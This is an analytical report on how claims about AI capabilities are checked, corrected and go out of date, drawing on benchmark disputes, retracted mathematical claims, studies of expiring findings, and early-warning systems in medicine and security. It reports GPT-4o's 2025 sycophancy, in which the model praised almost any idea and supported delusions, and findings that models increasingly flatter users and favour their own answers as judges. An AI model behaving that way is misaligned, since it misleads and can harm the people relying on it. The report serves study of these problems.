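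Anthropic said in its May update that the pace was slow because maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also said it had probably missed fixes that nobody announced. AI can't yet do all of the repair work. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without also changing how the program behaved. The researchers chose hard cases, so simpler repairs probably go better.

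| Claim in April | What the evidence showed by November |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws | Largely held up. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 by May with most still unchecked, though the model often overrated severity |
| AI could outdo all but the most skilled people | Plausible, but AISI did not test the model against people |
| Similar abilities would soon spread | Partly held up. OpenAI's models helped to find the PHP2Shell flaws in August |
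| The consequences could be severe | Unsettled. More flaws were probably exploited, but the share stayed about the same |

The last claim is the hardest to judge, because Anthropic restricted the model and warned defenders to prevent the harm it predicted. A year without that harm could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked.

### Demand, ability and use

Adverts on criminal forums are good evidence of what criminals want and where the market is heading. In 2023 they wanted a chatbot that wouldn't refuse requests, and by 2026 they wanted cheap access to the same models everyone else used. Adverts are poor evidence of what the models can do, because a seller can advertise one that doesn't work. Tests by developers and AISI can show that a model can take over a practice network, but not that anyone has used it to attack a real one.

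Evidence of use has to come from actual attacks, and people dispute that evidence too. Hughes and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that spies had used the company's coding tools to run existing hacking software on a larger scale, and a rebuttal that suggests many of the attempts failed. Both may be right, because an attacker who can try hundreds of targets with little effort can do serious harm even if most attempts fail.

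## How claims are corrected, and how long outdated ones last

People correct a false claim fastest when it is easy to check, a known expert is paying attention and the evidence is public. Mathematical claims often meet all three conditions. OpenAI's mathematical claims of 2025 and 2026 show how quickly a claim can be corrected and how soon the correction can go out of date.

### Erdős problems in 2025, 722 manuscripts in 2026

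Thomas Bloom runs ErdosProblems.com, a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and admitted the mistake.

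This claim was unusually easy to correct. It concerned specific problems, so citing one old paper for each was enough to refute it. Bloom had written the labels himself, so nobody could seriously dispute what they meant. Rivals also had a reason to publicise the mistake. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked it. By contrast, someone who reads that the Active Site trial proved AI doesn't help novices has to find the trial and understand a confidence interval to see the error.

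The correction could easily lead people to understate what AI can do. Finding ten solutions that the list's maintainer had missed is a useful ability, and mathematicians including Terence Tao stressed how useful AI had been.

By August 2026 the argument had shifted to whether OpenAI was following academic norms in its newest mathematical work (Scientific American, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). One critic, Fournier-Facio, said the company was now fully taking part in high-level research and should meet the same standards as mathematicians. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the results being correct and promised small updates to the paper that week.

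On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, attaching an explanation to each. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

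Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or about 0.4%, but that is a poor estimate of how many were wrong. Nobody can check 722 research papers in a day, so the true number could be higher. But all three withdrawals came from one mistake, so counting them as three separate failures would overstate how often the model failed. Judging how often it succeeds also requires knowing how many problems it tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts that number at about 4,000, so the model produced something worth posting on roughly 9% of them.

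A group of professional mathematicians who want to protect mathematics from AI also protested the release. They called it a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and Tao shared their statement. They objected that no mathematician had asked for this work, which doesn't depend on whether the proofs are correct.

Corrections need a model name and a date as much as the claims they correct do. "OpenAI's model only finds old papers" was a fair correction of a claim about GPT-5 in October 2025, but a year later it was false as a description of OpenAI's best model. Anyone who cited the Erdős episode to dismiss the October 2026 manuscripts would have been badly wrong. The new results didn't make Weil's post true either, because GPT-5 still hadn't solved those ten problems.

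### A model that seemed to get worse

Users often complain that a model has become worse since its release. If they are right, earlier claims about what it can do are out of date, even though its name is the same.

In April 2026 BridgeMind, a team that runs a coding benchmark, announced in a viral post that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. In a retest, the model's accuracy on a test of hallucination (making things up) had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft showed that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks included in both tests, the model's score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented answer.

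If every task counted equally, Opus 4.6 must have scored about 64% on the 24 new tasks. The simplest explanation for the lower overall score is that the new tasks were harder. (Calcraft's 87.6% doesn't match the 83.3% on the leaderboard, perhaps because the two use different measures, so the 64% is approximate.)

Six tasks would be too few even for a fair comparison. When tasks are drawn at random from a larger pool and each is either passed or failed, the standard error of a score is

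√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the model's true success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For a model that succeeds 85% of the time, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with six tasks, 6.5 with 30 and 3 with 150.

Scores also vary when the tasks stay the same. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026), an engineer at a software company, gave one model the same 150 mathematics problems ten times without changing anything. Its accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by three points or more. Someone who saw only two of the runs could have sincerely reported that the model had got worse. Arnob then compared the runs problem by problem, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty, and found no significant change between any of them.

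Calcraft showed that BridgeMind had no good evidence for its claim, but users may still have been getting worse results. Anthropic had introduced a feature that let Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason, and later set the default effort to medium. Okoth also cites an analysis of more than 6,800 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, which found that reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. The number of files the model read for each one it edited fell from 6.6 to 2.0. These figures measure effort, not success, but they make the complaints plausible. The claim that Opus 4.6 does less by default is different from the claim that it has become less capable, and a user who raised the effort setting might have found no decline at all.

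A similar argument took place in 2023. VentureBeat's *Not just in your head* reported a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) examined the result and found no evidence that the model had become less capable. It had started to respond differently to certain prompts, so users needed slightly different ones to get the same performance, and software that relied on the old prompts could still perform worse.

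A better test for decline needs fixed questions, fixed settings and many repetitions. In September 2026, a developer who writes as NinjaHawk started one for Claude Opus 5.5, two and a half days after its release. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports that about 97% of 2,336 candidate questions were useless because the model always got them right or always got them wrong. The project kept 78 that the model sometimes missed and ran them every day. Accuracy was 58.4% over the first ten days, 59.2% over the next ten and 57.1% over the last ten. The last change was −1.5 points with a standard error of 1.8, so the data fit anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

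This is fairly good evidence against a large decline in Opus 5.5 under those settings. But the project kept the same version of the coding tool and the same settings throughout, so it could miss a change in the defaults. Changes like that probably led to many of the complaints about Opus 4.6.

### Notes on X and retractions in journals

On X, the main public way to correct a mistaken claim about AI is Community Notes, which lets users attach an explanation to a misleading post. Users propose notes and others rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people with differing perspectives rate it helpful, so a simple majority isn't enough (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*).

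Most proposed notes are never rated helpful. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found 91,452 posts with notes rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025, in more than 60 languages. That is about 125 a day across all of X, half of them in English. Most posts don't need a note, so this count doesn't show what share of misleading posts go uncorrected. Estimating that share would require checking a random sample of posts.

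The need for broad agreement probably affects which claims about AI get a note. Enthusiasts and sceptics could both accept a note saying that BridgeMind's two scores came from different tasks. They are much less likely to agree on one saying a new model is no breakthrough, and few raters could judge a claim about an unpublished exploit. False claims that AI can't do something may escape notes as easily as they escape fact-checkers.

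Notes also arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found large drops in engagement after a note appears, but a note can't undo earlier reshares. Its overall effect is roughly

share of all reshares prevented = drop after the note × share of reshares still to come

Suppose a note on a post halves the reshares that follow it. The note prevents 37.5% of the post's expected reshares if it appears after a quarter of them have happened, but only 12.5% if it appears after three-quarters. Writing and rating a note usually takes hours, and a post about a new model may get most of its attention on the first day. The note also doesn't appear on new posts that paraphrase the claim.

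Formal corrections in science take far longer. Science Chronicle (2025) cites a study of retracted COVID-19 papers that found a median time to retraction of 29 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and 139 days for journal articles. These figures cover only papers that were eventually retracted, so they don't show how many wrong ones stayed up. But they suggest that peer review, which can prevent mistakes, can also make them harder to remove.

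In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on students' performance. The journal later retracted it over doubts about its reliability. By then the study had hundreds of citations and had spread widely online, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The retraction doesn't remove those citations. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help students, only that this study was poor evidence that it does.

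### Findings that stop being true

Some claims are correct when they appear, so they need no retraction, but they become false when developers release better models. Usually nobody announces that these claims are out of date.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how often this happens. (Zou also co-wrote the 2023 study of GPT-4.) They took 50 widely cited findings about language models, from papers dated late 2022 to late 2025, and repeated the tests on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of those papers, Walters and Wilder (2023), found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented references, though some still did.

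For each finding, Queen and Zou calculated a relative effect size, *e*, which equals 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it has vanished. They plotted *e* against the models' release dates, fitted a trend line, and read off the line's value for 30 September 2026. If no more than a fifth of the original effect remained, they classed the finding as expired.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
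|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing references, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, vulnerability to jailbreaks, invented names of software packages, trouble with questions that need two steps |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own answers when acting as judges, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

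The findings that expired were mostly plain failures at a task. Developers can train a model to count letters because there is a right answer. Preferences are probably harder to fix, since the correct behaviour is less obvious and users may like being praised. One exception is an old finding that models prefer abstracts written by AI, which has reversed in the fitted trend.

"Expired" describes the trend across models, so some individual models may still show the effect strongly. Someone choosing a small, cheap model should therefore test it instead of assuming that an old weakness is gone. Expiry dates are also rough. The oldest models in the panel came out in July 2024, so the date for any effect that faded earlier depends heavily on the fitted line.

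The percentages may not apply to findings in general, because Queen and Zou describe their 50 findings only as widely cited, and widely cited findings are not a random sample. Striking failures get attention, which makes developers likely to fix them, so well-known weaknesses may disappear sooner than obscure ones. Papers may also be widely cited because their results were unusually large, partly by luck, and such effects tend to shrink in a repeat test even if models haven't improved. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should catch some of this.

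More importantly for claims about danger, most of the 50 findings describe things that models did badly. The study is therefore good evidence that claims understating a model's abilities go out of date, but it provides little evidence about claims that a model can do something. Those should last longer because a later model can usually do what an earlier one could, although a company can still block an ability with safeguards or stop offering the model.

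The study's own finding was also distorted in retelling. Queen and Zou wrote that within 15 months of publication, most of the claims they tested either no longer held or had become substantially weaker. Turner (2026) quotes this sentence in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, an otherwise careful blog post, but says that most of the claims "are no longer true after a few months". This shortens the period and treats weakened claims as false. Even by September 2026, fewer than half of the claims had expired.

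Gubailovsky's (2026) article on the Russian site TechInsider was headlined *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"). One finding about praise did get stronger, but six of the eleven on sycophancy and deception expired. The article puts the average life of an effect at about 16 months, ranging from six weeks, for overthinking simple arithmetic, to more than three years. If that average includes only expired findings, it understates how long findings last, because the other 28 still hold. A chart with the article shows about 60% of the weaknesses still noticeable two years after publication. If findings kept expiring at that rate, half would be gone after about 2.7 years.

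### Old models in new papers

A finding can also be out of date when it is published. Turner cites an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One*, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. The methods section shows that the AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The journal received the paper in December 2025, so peer review accounts for only about four months of the delay. Turner thinks the study is sound and notes that its discussion section acknowledges the problem. But people who see only the conclusion will take it as a statement about AI in 2026.

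Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a similar case, a study warning that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards. The study tested models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of which were outdated by the time of the article. The warning may well still apply, since newer models don't necessarily behave more ethically as therapists, but the study's results can't show whether it does.

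The problem is probably growing. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracked 62 models through about 108,000 papers and found that the time a model took to reach its peak use in research fell by 27% with each later year of release. At that rate, a model released two years after another peaks in about half the time, while journals still take months to publish. Turner advises posting results as preprints first, which makes sense for this kind of claim, although preprints also let more mistakes through.

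Language models can also keep old findings in circulation. A model that learned mostly from text about its predecessors may describe their weaknesses as current, much as the automated website described GPT-5.6 Sol as fictional.

Researchers could also choose questions whose answers last longer. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that nobody needs to know whether one obsolete model beat another. He recommends looking for behaviour that all the tested models share, which is more likely to be a general feature of the technology. This helps, but shared behaviour can also change. For example, language models once commonly invented references, a fault that has nearly disappeared from the best ones.

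Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested something close to Reiter's idea. Models from five companies acted as investors, choosing which startups to fund and how much to invest. The startups differed only in their founders' gender, origin and university. Over 13 months and 248,400 requests, the successors of retired models showed the same bias as the models they replaced, but its size and form had changed significantly. Even a model with the same name showed a different pattern a year later. Facchini concludes that people should audit whole classes of models, record which version gave each answer, and repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

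Providers gave between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. Once a model is gone, nobody outside the company can rerun the original test, so it may become impossible to tell whether an old claim about it is outdated or was wrong from the start.

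## How useful public posts have been as early warnings

Developers' descriptions of their own models can also be wrong or out of date, and users have sometimes noticed first. These cases are the main reason to treat public posts as possible early warnings, but nobody has counted how often similar posts about AI were wrong. Researchers in disease surveillance, drug safety and software security have measured how well online reports work as warnings, with mixed results.

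### Three cases in which users were early

In May 2020 OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that the model failed at most simple multiplication. By July, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had found that they could often get the right answer to a problem by writing a scene in which a character works through it step by step. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists several of the original threads from 4chan, an anonymous forum, and two Twitter posts dated 17 July 2020. Academic papers on the same idea followed in 2021 and, under the name "chain-of-thought", in January 2022, about 18 months after the players found it.

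In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern uses a simple calculation to explain why writing out the steps of a problem helps a model solve it. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it solves the whole problem with probability *p*^*n*. For five steps, that is 59% when *p* is 90% and 95% when *p* is 99%. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, so a small gain per step becomes a large gain overall.

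The early posts were hard to judge at the time. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (Robertson, 2020), a LessWrong post, describes getting GPT-3 to add up a list by splitting the job into simpler parts. Robertson thought any patient person could reproduce this in an hour. A commenter tried the opening question and got a useless answer, and had also tried examples from a Reddit collection of amazing GPT-3 results without getting anything nearly as impressive. Robertson replied that the commenter had probably given up too soon, and admitted to having almost quit several times. Another commenter warned that the examples that spread best would be those that hid how much of the work the human was doing.

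Matuschak argues in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that it may be impossible to evaluate models reliably before release, given the delay in discovering that a model anyone could use was much more capable than people had thought. The case does show that a developer's report of failure can understate a model's ability because of weak elicitation. Testers now routinely let models reason before answering, which closes this gap but not others that nobody has found yet.

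It is less certain that the players influenced the industry than that they found the technique first. In the summary of an April 2026 article for *The Atlantic*, the journalist Reisner describes the industry as "just copying a trick" that gamers invented. According to Gwern, several groups rediscovered it, which could have happened without anyone copying the players.

In April 2025 users and OpenAI recognised a fault in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of an update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT started to praise almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began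 restoring the old version on Monday.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before release, ahead of any public complaints, that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because it had no release test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also thinks it probably made the flattery worse by starting to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Users' quick ratings therefore probably helped cause and hide the problem, while their written complaints later helped expose it. This may be because people enjoy a compliment in one answer and object only when they see the pattern.

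The accuracy of leak accounts is much harder to measure. Axios calls the rumor mill as a whole "sometimes wrong" but gives no hit rate for any account. In August 2026 people on X were discussing a coming OpenAI model called Astra, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported test results for GPT-6 Astra in September. The name was right, but the speculation began with a post by an OpenAI employee, so it is weak evidence of leakers' skill. Others expected the successor to Fable 5 to be called Fable 5.1, which they could have guessed without inside knowledge.

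| Case | First known public posts | Official recognition | Similar posts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 does better in steps | July 2020 | Research papers in 2021 and January 2022 | Unknown, though one user failed to get comparable results |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Exact date unclear; the release began on 24 April 2025 | Clear to OpenAI by 27 April, public statement on 29 April | Unknown |
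| Names of unreleased models | Different for each model | The developer's announcement | Unknown |

The last column matters most for anyone who wants to use such posts as warnings. If people remember 20 posts that were right, a new post of that kind deserves a lot of attention if 40 similar posts appeared in total, but almost none if 20,000 did. Journalists write about the players who discovered something, not the tricks that did nothing. The complaint that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" looked much like the complaints about GPT-4o, but its main evidence was a comparison of two different tests.

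A leak account can earn a reputation for accuracy by luck. Suppose 100 accounts each answer five yes-or-no questions about coming models by tossing a coin. About three of them would get all five right, and their followers would have good reason to think them reliable. To separate skill from luck, someone would have to record every prediction when it appears, including those the accounts later delete.

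### Disease outbreaks

ProMED, an email list and website founded in 1994, is probably the best-known system for turning informal reports into warnings of disease. It draws on doctors, readers and news reports. A moderator who knows the subject checks whether a report is plausible and where it came from, then publishes it with comments. If a report seems important but nobody has confirmed it, ProMED can publish it as a request for information from readers.

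On 10 February 2003, ProMED published a question about rumored deaths and closed hospitals in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, an early public sign of SARS. On 30 December 2019, it published a request for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. An editor had heard about discussions on Chinese social media and looked for a second source before publishing. The World Health Organization asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. International rules require countries to give at least an initial reply to such a request within 24 hours, so an unconfirmed report can start an official check.

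ProMED is also famous because people remember its successes, but its method doesn't depend on every report being right. Readers can see which reports are unconfirmed, and laboratory tests can eventually confirm or rule out most of them. But checking reports takes skilled people, and many of ProMED's moderators went on strike in 2023 over its funding.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated current flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came from doctors and arrived a week or two late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, reported that Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's.

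Part of the trouble was the way Google chose its search terms. Its engineers looked through 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they follow the same seasons as flu, as searches about high-school basketball do. The system then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

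Lazer and colleagues also suspected that the link between searches and illness had changed because Google kept altering its search engine. For example, its suggestions of related searches could lead healthy people to look up flu treatments, which would make searches a less reliable sign of illness even if nobody faked a search.

Searches still contained some useful information. Lazer and colleagues found that the average error of Google Flu Trends was 56% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's older figures, but combining the two reduced the projection's error by about a quarter. In 2015 Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published ARGO, a method that combines searches with past CDC data and keeps recalculating the weight of each search term. It was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, a 2022 study by Konstantinos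 Katsikopoulos and colleagues, found that simply repeating the most recent CDC figure was also more accurate than Google Flu Trends.

### Drug side effects

Patients complain about medicines online, so regulators and drug companies hoped that posts would reveal side effects sooner than official reports. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* gives the results of a test by WEB-RADR, a European research project. The researchers took two sets of known problems, 200 confirmed safety signals and 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration had made to drug labels, and checked how many stood out statistically in Twitter and Facebook posts before the authorities recognised them. They ran the same test on VigiBase, the WHO's database of reported side effects.

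| Known problems | Found early in Twitter and Facebook posts, at best | Found early in VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 confirmed safety signals | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| 62 changes to US drug labels | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The researchers concluded that broad searches of social media performed poorly and should not take resources from other safety work. Posts could still be worth adding if they revealed problems that VigiBase missed, which depends on how much the 31 and the 66 overlap.

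The result may be poor partly because the people who post aren't typical patients. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on the website AskaPatient with official US reports for two drugs. People who reviewed the cholesterol drug atorvastatin were on average ten years younger than the patients in the official reports. Among cases of muscle pain, the side effect the study tracked, 2.5% of those on the website were serious, compared with 38.2% of those in the official reports. People who are very ill may be less likely to write a review.

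WEB-RADR's verdict may also be too harsh. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a later review of 60 studies published since 2017, criticises the project for recognising side effects mainly by matching strings of text, an approach it calls extremely basic even for its time. A search for "muscle pain", for example, would miss a post that says "my legs are killing me". The review also notes that WEB-RADR itself saw promise in areas that official reports cover badly, such as drugs taken during pregnancy.

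This resembles an underclaim about an AI model, because a poor result with a crude method became a general claim about social media. Current language models should be far better at understanding such posts. They would catch complaints that the crude method missed, but they wouldn't make very ill people post more often, so WEB-RADR's numbers are weak evidence either way about what is possible now.

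### Attacks on software

Tweets did better at showing which software flaws attackers were using. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015) collected 287,717 tweets that mentioned a flaw by its catalogue number, posted from February 2014 to January 2015. They kept 5,865 flaws that became public in that period. According to records from the security company Symantec, attackers had used only 77 of these, or 1.3%.

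The researchers trained a program to separate the 77 from the rest using 67 features: 31 words, 12 statistics about the tweets and the people who posted them, 7 parts of the official severity score, and 17 items from public databases of flaws. The word "patch" was a clue to real attacks, because people often tell others to update once attacks have begun. The word "0day" was not a useful clue, since many users seem to think it means any new flaw, although strictly it refers to one that attackers used before it became public.

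In a simulation that added one tweet at a time, 45% of the program's alerts were correct, and the median alert came two days before Symantec's first record of an attack. Alerts based on the severity score alone would have been correct at most 9% of the time. An alert from the program therefore raised the probability that a flaw was under attack from 1.3% to 45%, a likelihood ratio of about 62. If only one flaw in a thousand had been under attack, an alert with the same likelihood ratio would have been correct about 6% of the time.

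The 45% figure is probably a little low, because Symantec's records left out some real attacks, especially on Linux. The two-day lead did not apply to every flaw, and in about a fifth of cases the first tweet appeared after Symantec had recorded an attack. For Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, the program raised an alert three hours after the first tweet, and other researchers detected attacks 21 hours after the flaw became public.

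Tweets also revealed flaws before their official publication. Sabottke and colleagues found 47 apparent cases, but 11 were mistyped catalogue numbers. Thirteen were leaks by people involved in confidential preparations, much like the PHP2Shell leak that moved a fix forward by a day. Another 13 came from disagreements about when to publish.

Anyone can post on Twitter, so the researchers simulated attempts to fool the program. A thousand fake accounts cost $17 at the time.

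- Someone who posted random flaw numbers and security words could not push the share of correct alerts below 50%, even with a million tweets.
- Someone who copied the vocabulary of real warnings could reduce it to about 30%.
- Someone who also gave the fake accounts realistic profiles could reduce it to about 20% with just over 300,000 tweets.

The program still beat the severity score in the worst case. The attackers could add tweets but couldn't delete honest ones or change the databases. Using only the most informative fifth of users worked about as well as using everyone, and would shut out most fake accounts. But the simulated attackers wrote crude tweets. A language model can now write thousands of varied, convincing ones, so the third kind of attack is probably much easier than it was in 2015.

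A greater weakness is that the researchers mostly trained and tested the program on flaws from the same year. They acknowledge that this limits how well they could measure changes over time, the problem that ruined Google Flu Trends. An older method for predicting published attack code was right 87.5% of the time on flaws from 1991 to 2007. Sabottke and colleagues could not reproduce that performance on flaws from 2014, partly because they had less data and far fewer flaws had attack code in the main public archive by then.

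Later work has tried to predict when attacks will come as well as whether they will. *Using Twitter to Predict When Vulnerabilities will be Exploited* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used a model in which each tweet temporarily makes further tweets more likely. The model's error in predicting the date was 37.2% smaller than that of adapted versions of older methods. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a free service that many security teams use, included Twitter mentions among many other inputs in its 2023 version. Twitter mentions seem best used this way, as one input that other evidence can outweigh. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data the same year, which has made such research harder to repeat.

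### When public posts are worth watching

These cases suggest that public posts are useful when there are many independent observers, a quick test can confirm a report, the relation between what people post and what is happening is stable, and faking brings little reward. These conditions come from comparing a handful of systems, so they are a reasonable guide but not an established result.

GPT-4o had a huge number of users. They had surely read one another's complaints, but most could also report something they had seen in their own conversations. Far fewer people can observe a restricted or unreleased model, and the public often can't tell how many have. Even when a model is released, few people could recognise dangerous biological advice. The number of observers matters less when somebody checks each report, as at ProMED, which can start with a single email.

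The most important condition for a useful early warning may be that others can test the claim quickly. Anyone could check GPT-3's arithmetic with a calculator or ask GPT-4o to judge a terrible business plan. Some claims about hacking are nearly as easy for an expert to check, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but publishing it would help attackers. Claims that a model helps novices do laboratory work take far longer to test, and developers had released newer models before Active Site's trial was over.

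The relation between posts and what they are used to measure is probably less stable for AI capability than for flu. Every new model changes what people think is worth posting, and a developer's announcement can cause a burst of posts without any change in what the model can do. Familiar words also change meaning, so "it can code" described a much more modest ability in 2021 than in 2026. A system trained on posts about one generation of models would need constant retraining against real tests, just as ARGO is retrained against official flu figures.

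Patients who describe muscle pain on a review site gain almost nothing by lying, but leakers, developers and sellers on criminal forums often gain from exaggerating what AI can do. Rivals and critics can also gain from calling a model useless. Early-warning systems can fail even without fakery, as Google Flu Trends did.

| Claim | Many independent observers | Quick test | Stable relation | Little reward for faking |
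|---|---|---|---|---|
| A released chatbot flatters its users | Yes | Yes | Fairly stable | Mostly |
| A prompt improves a released model's arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Changes with each model | Mostly |
| A released model writes working exploits | Some | Yes, for experts | Changes with each model | No |
| A model helps novices make biological weapons | Few | No | Unknown | No |
| An unreleased model has broken encryption | Very few | Not for outsiders | Unknown | No |

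Public posts are therefore most dependable for faults that ordinary users run into and can show to others. They are least dependable for the most dangerous capabilities, which do worst on nearly every condition. Posts about these capabilities can still be right, as the encryption rumors partly were, but the number of posts, or a rise in it, is poor evidence. A single post that gives a model version, a method and a result an expert can check is better evidence. The same details make reports of failure useful, because readers can see how hard the user tried.

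## How to weigh an online report of a dangerous capability

An evaluator who finds a detailed post about a dangerous capability has to decide whether to ignore the claim, test it or restrict the model. The decision depends on how probable the claim is and how bad a mistake in either direction would be. Six steps help the evaluator judge these separately.

1. Restate the claim with all its parts, from the model version to the number of attempts, and mark any that are missing instead of guessing them.
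2. Trace the report to its first observation, meaning the person who actually ran the model.
3. Judge the source and the content separately.
4. Set a prior, the probability of the claim before counting this report. It is best to write it down before studying the post closely.
5. Estimate the likelihood ratio, by asking how probable this report would be if the claim were true and if it were false.
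6. Compare the resulting probability with the cost of each possible action.

The steps come from statistics, intelligence work and medicine. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on claims about AI.

### Rating the source and the content

Intelligence services have long had a method for the third step, usually called the Admiralty code. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. It uses a letter to rate the source's reliability and a number to rate the information's credibility.

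| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Cannot be judged | 6: Cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean there is too little information to judge, so the lowest ratings are E and 5. An account that appeared yesterday gets an F because it has no record, while an account with a bad record gets an E. A leak account that is usually right might get B5 for a claim that conflicts with everything else known about a model. An unknown user who posts a complete and sensible log might get F2. The letter should also depend on the subject, since an account with a good record on release dates may have no record on what models can do.

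People find it hard to rate a source's reliability separately from a report's accuracy. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is natural, because reliable sources tend to send true reports, but raters who give three-quarters of the rated reports the same rating are probably doing it out of habit.

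Samet then tested 37 army captains twice, two weeks apart, near the end of an intelligence course. Under the army's manual, officers were supposed to rate the source and the information independently, but only ten captains treated the two scales as independent. The others assumed, for example, that a report from a B source would most likely also carry a 2. When the captains turned ratings into probabilities, each was fairly consistent between sessions, but they differed widely from one another. "Possibly true" meant a 40% chance to one captain and an 80% chance to another. They agreed much better on which of two ratings was stronger, so the code seems more useful for ranking reports than for telling a colleague how probable one is. These results may be too favourable, because Samet excluded 12 other officers for giving incoherent answers.

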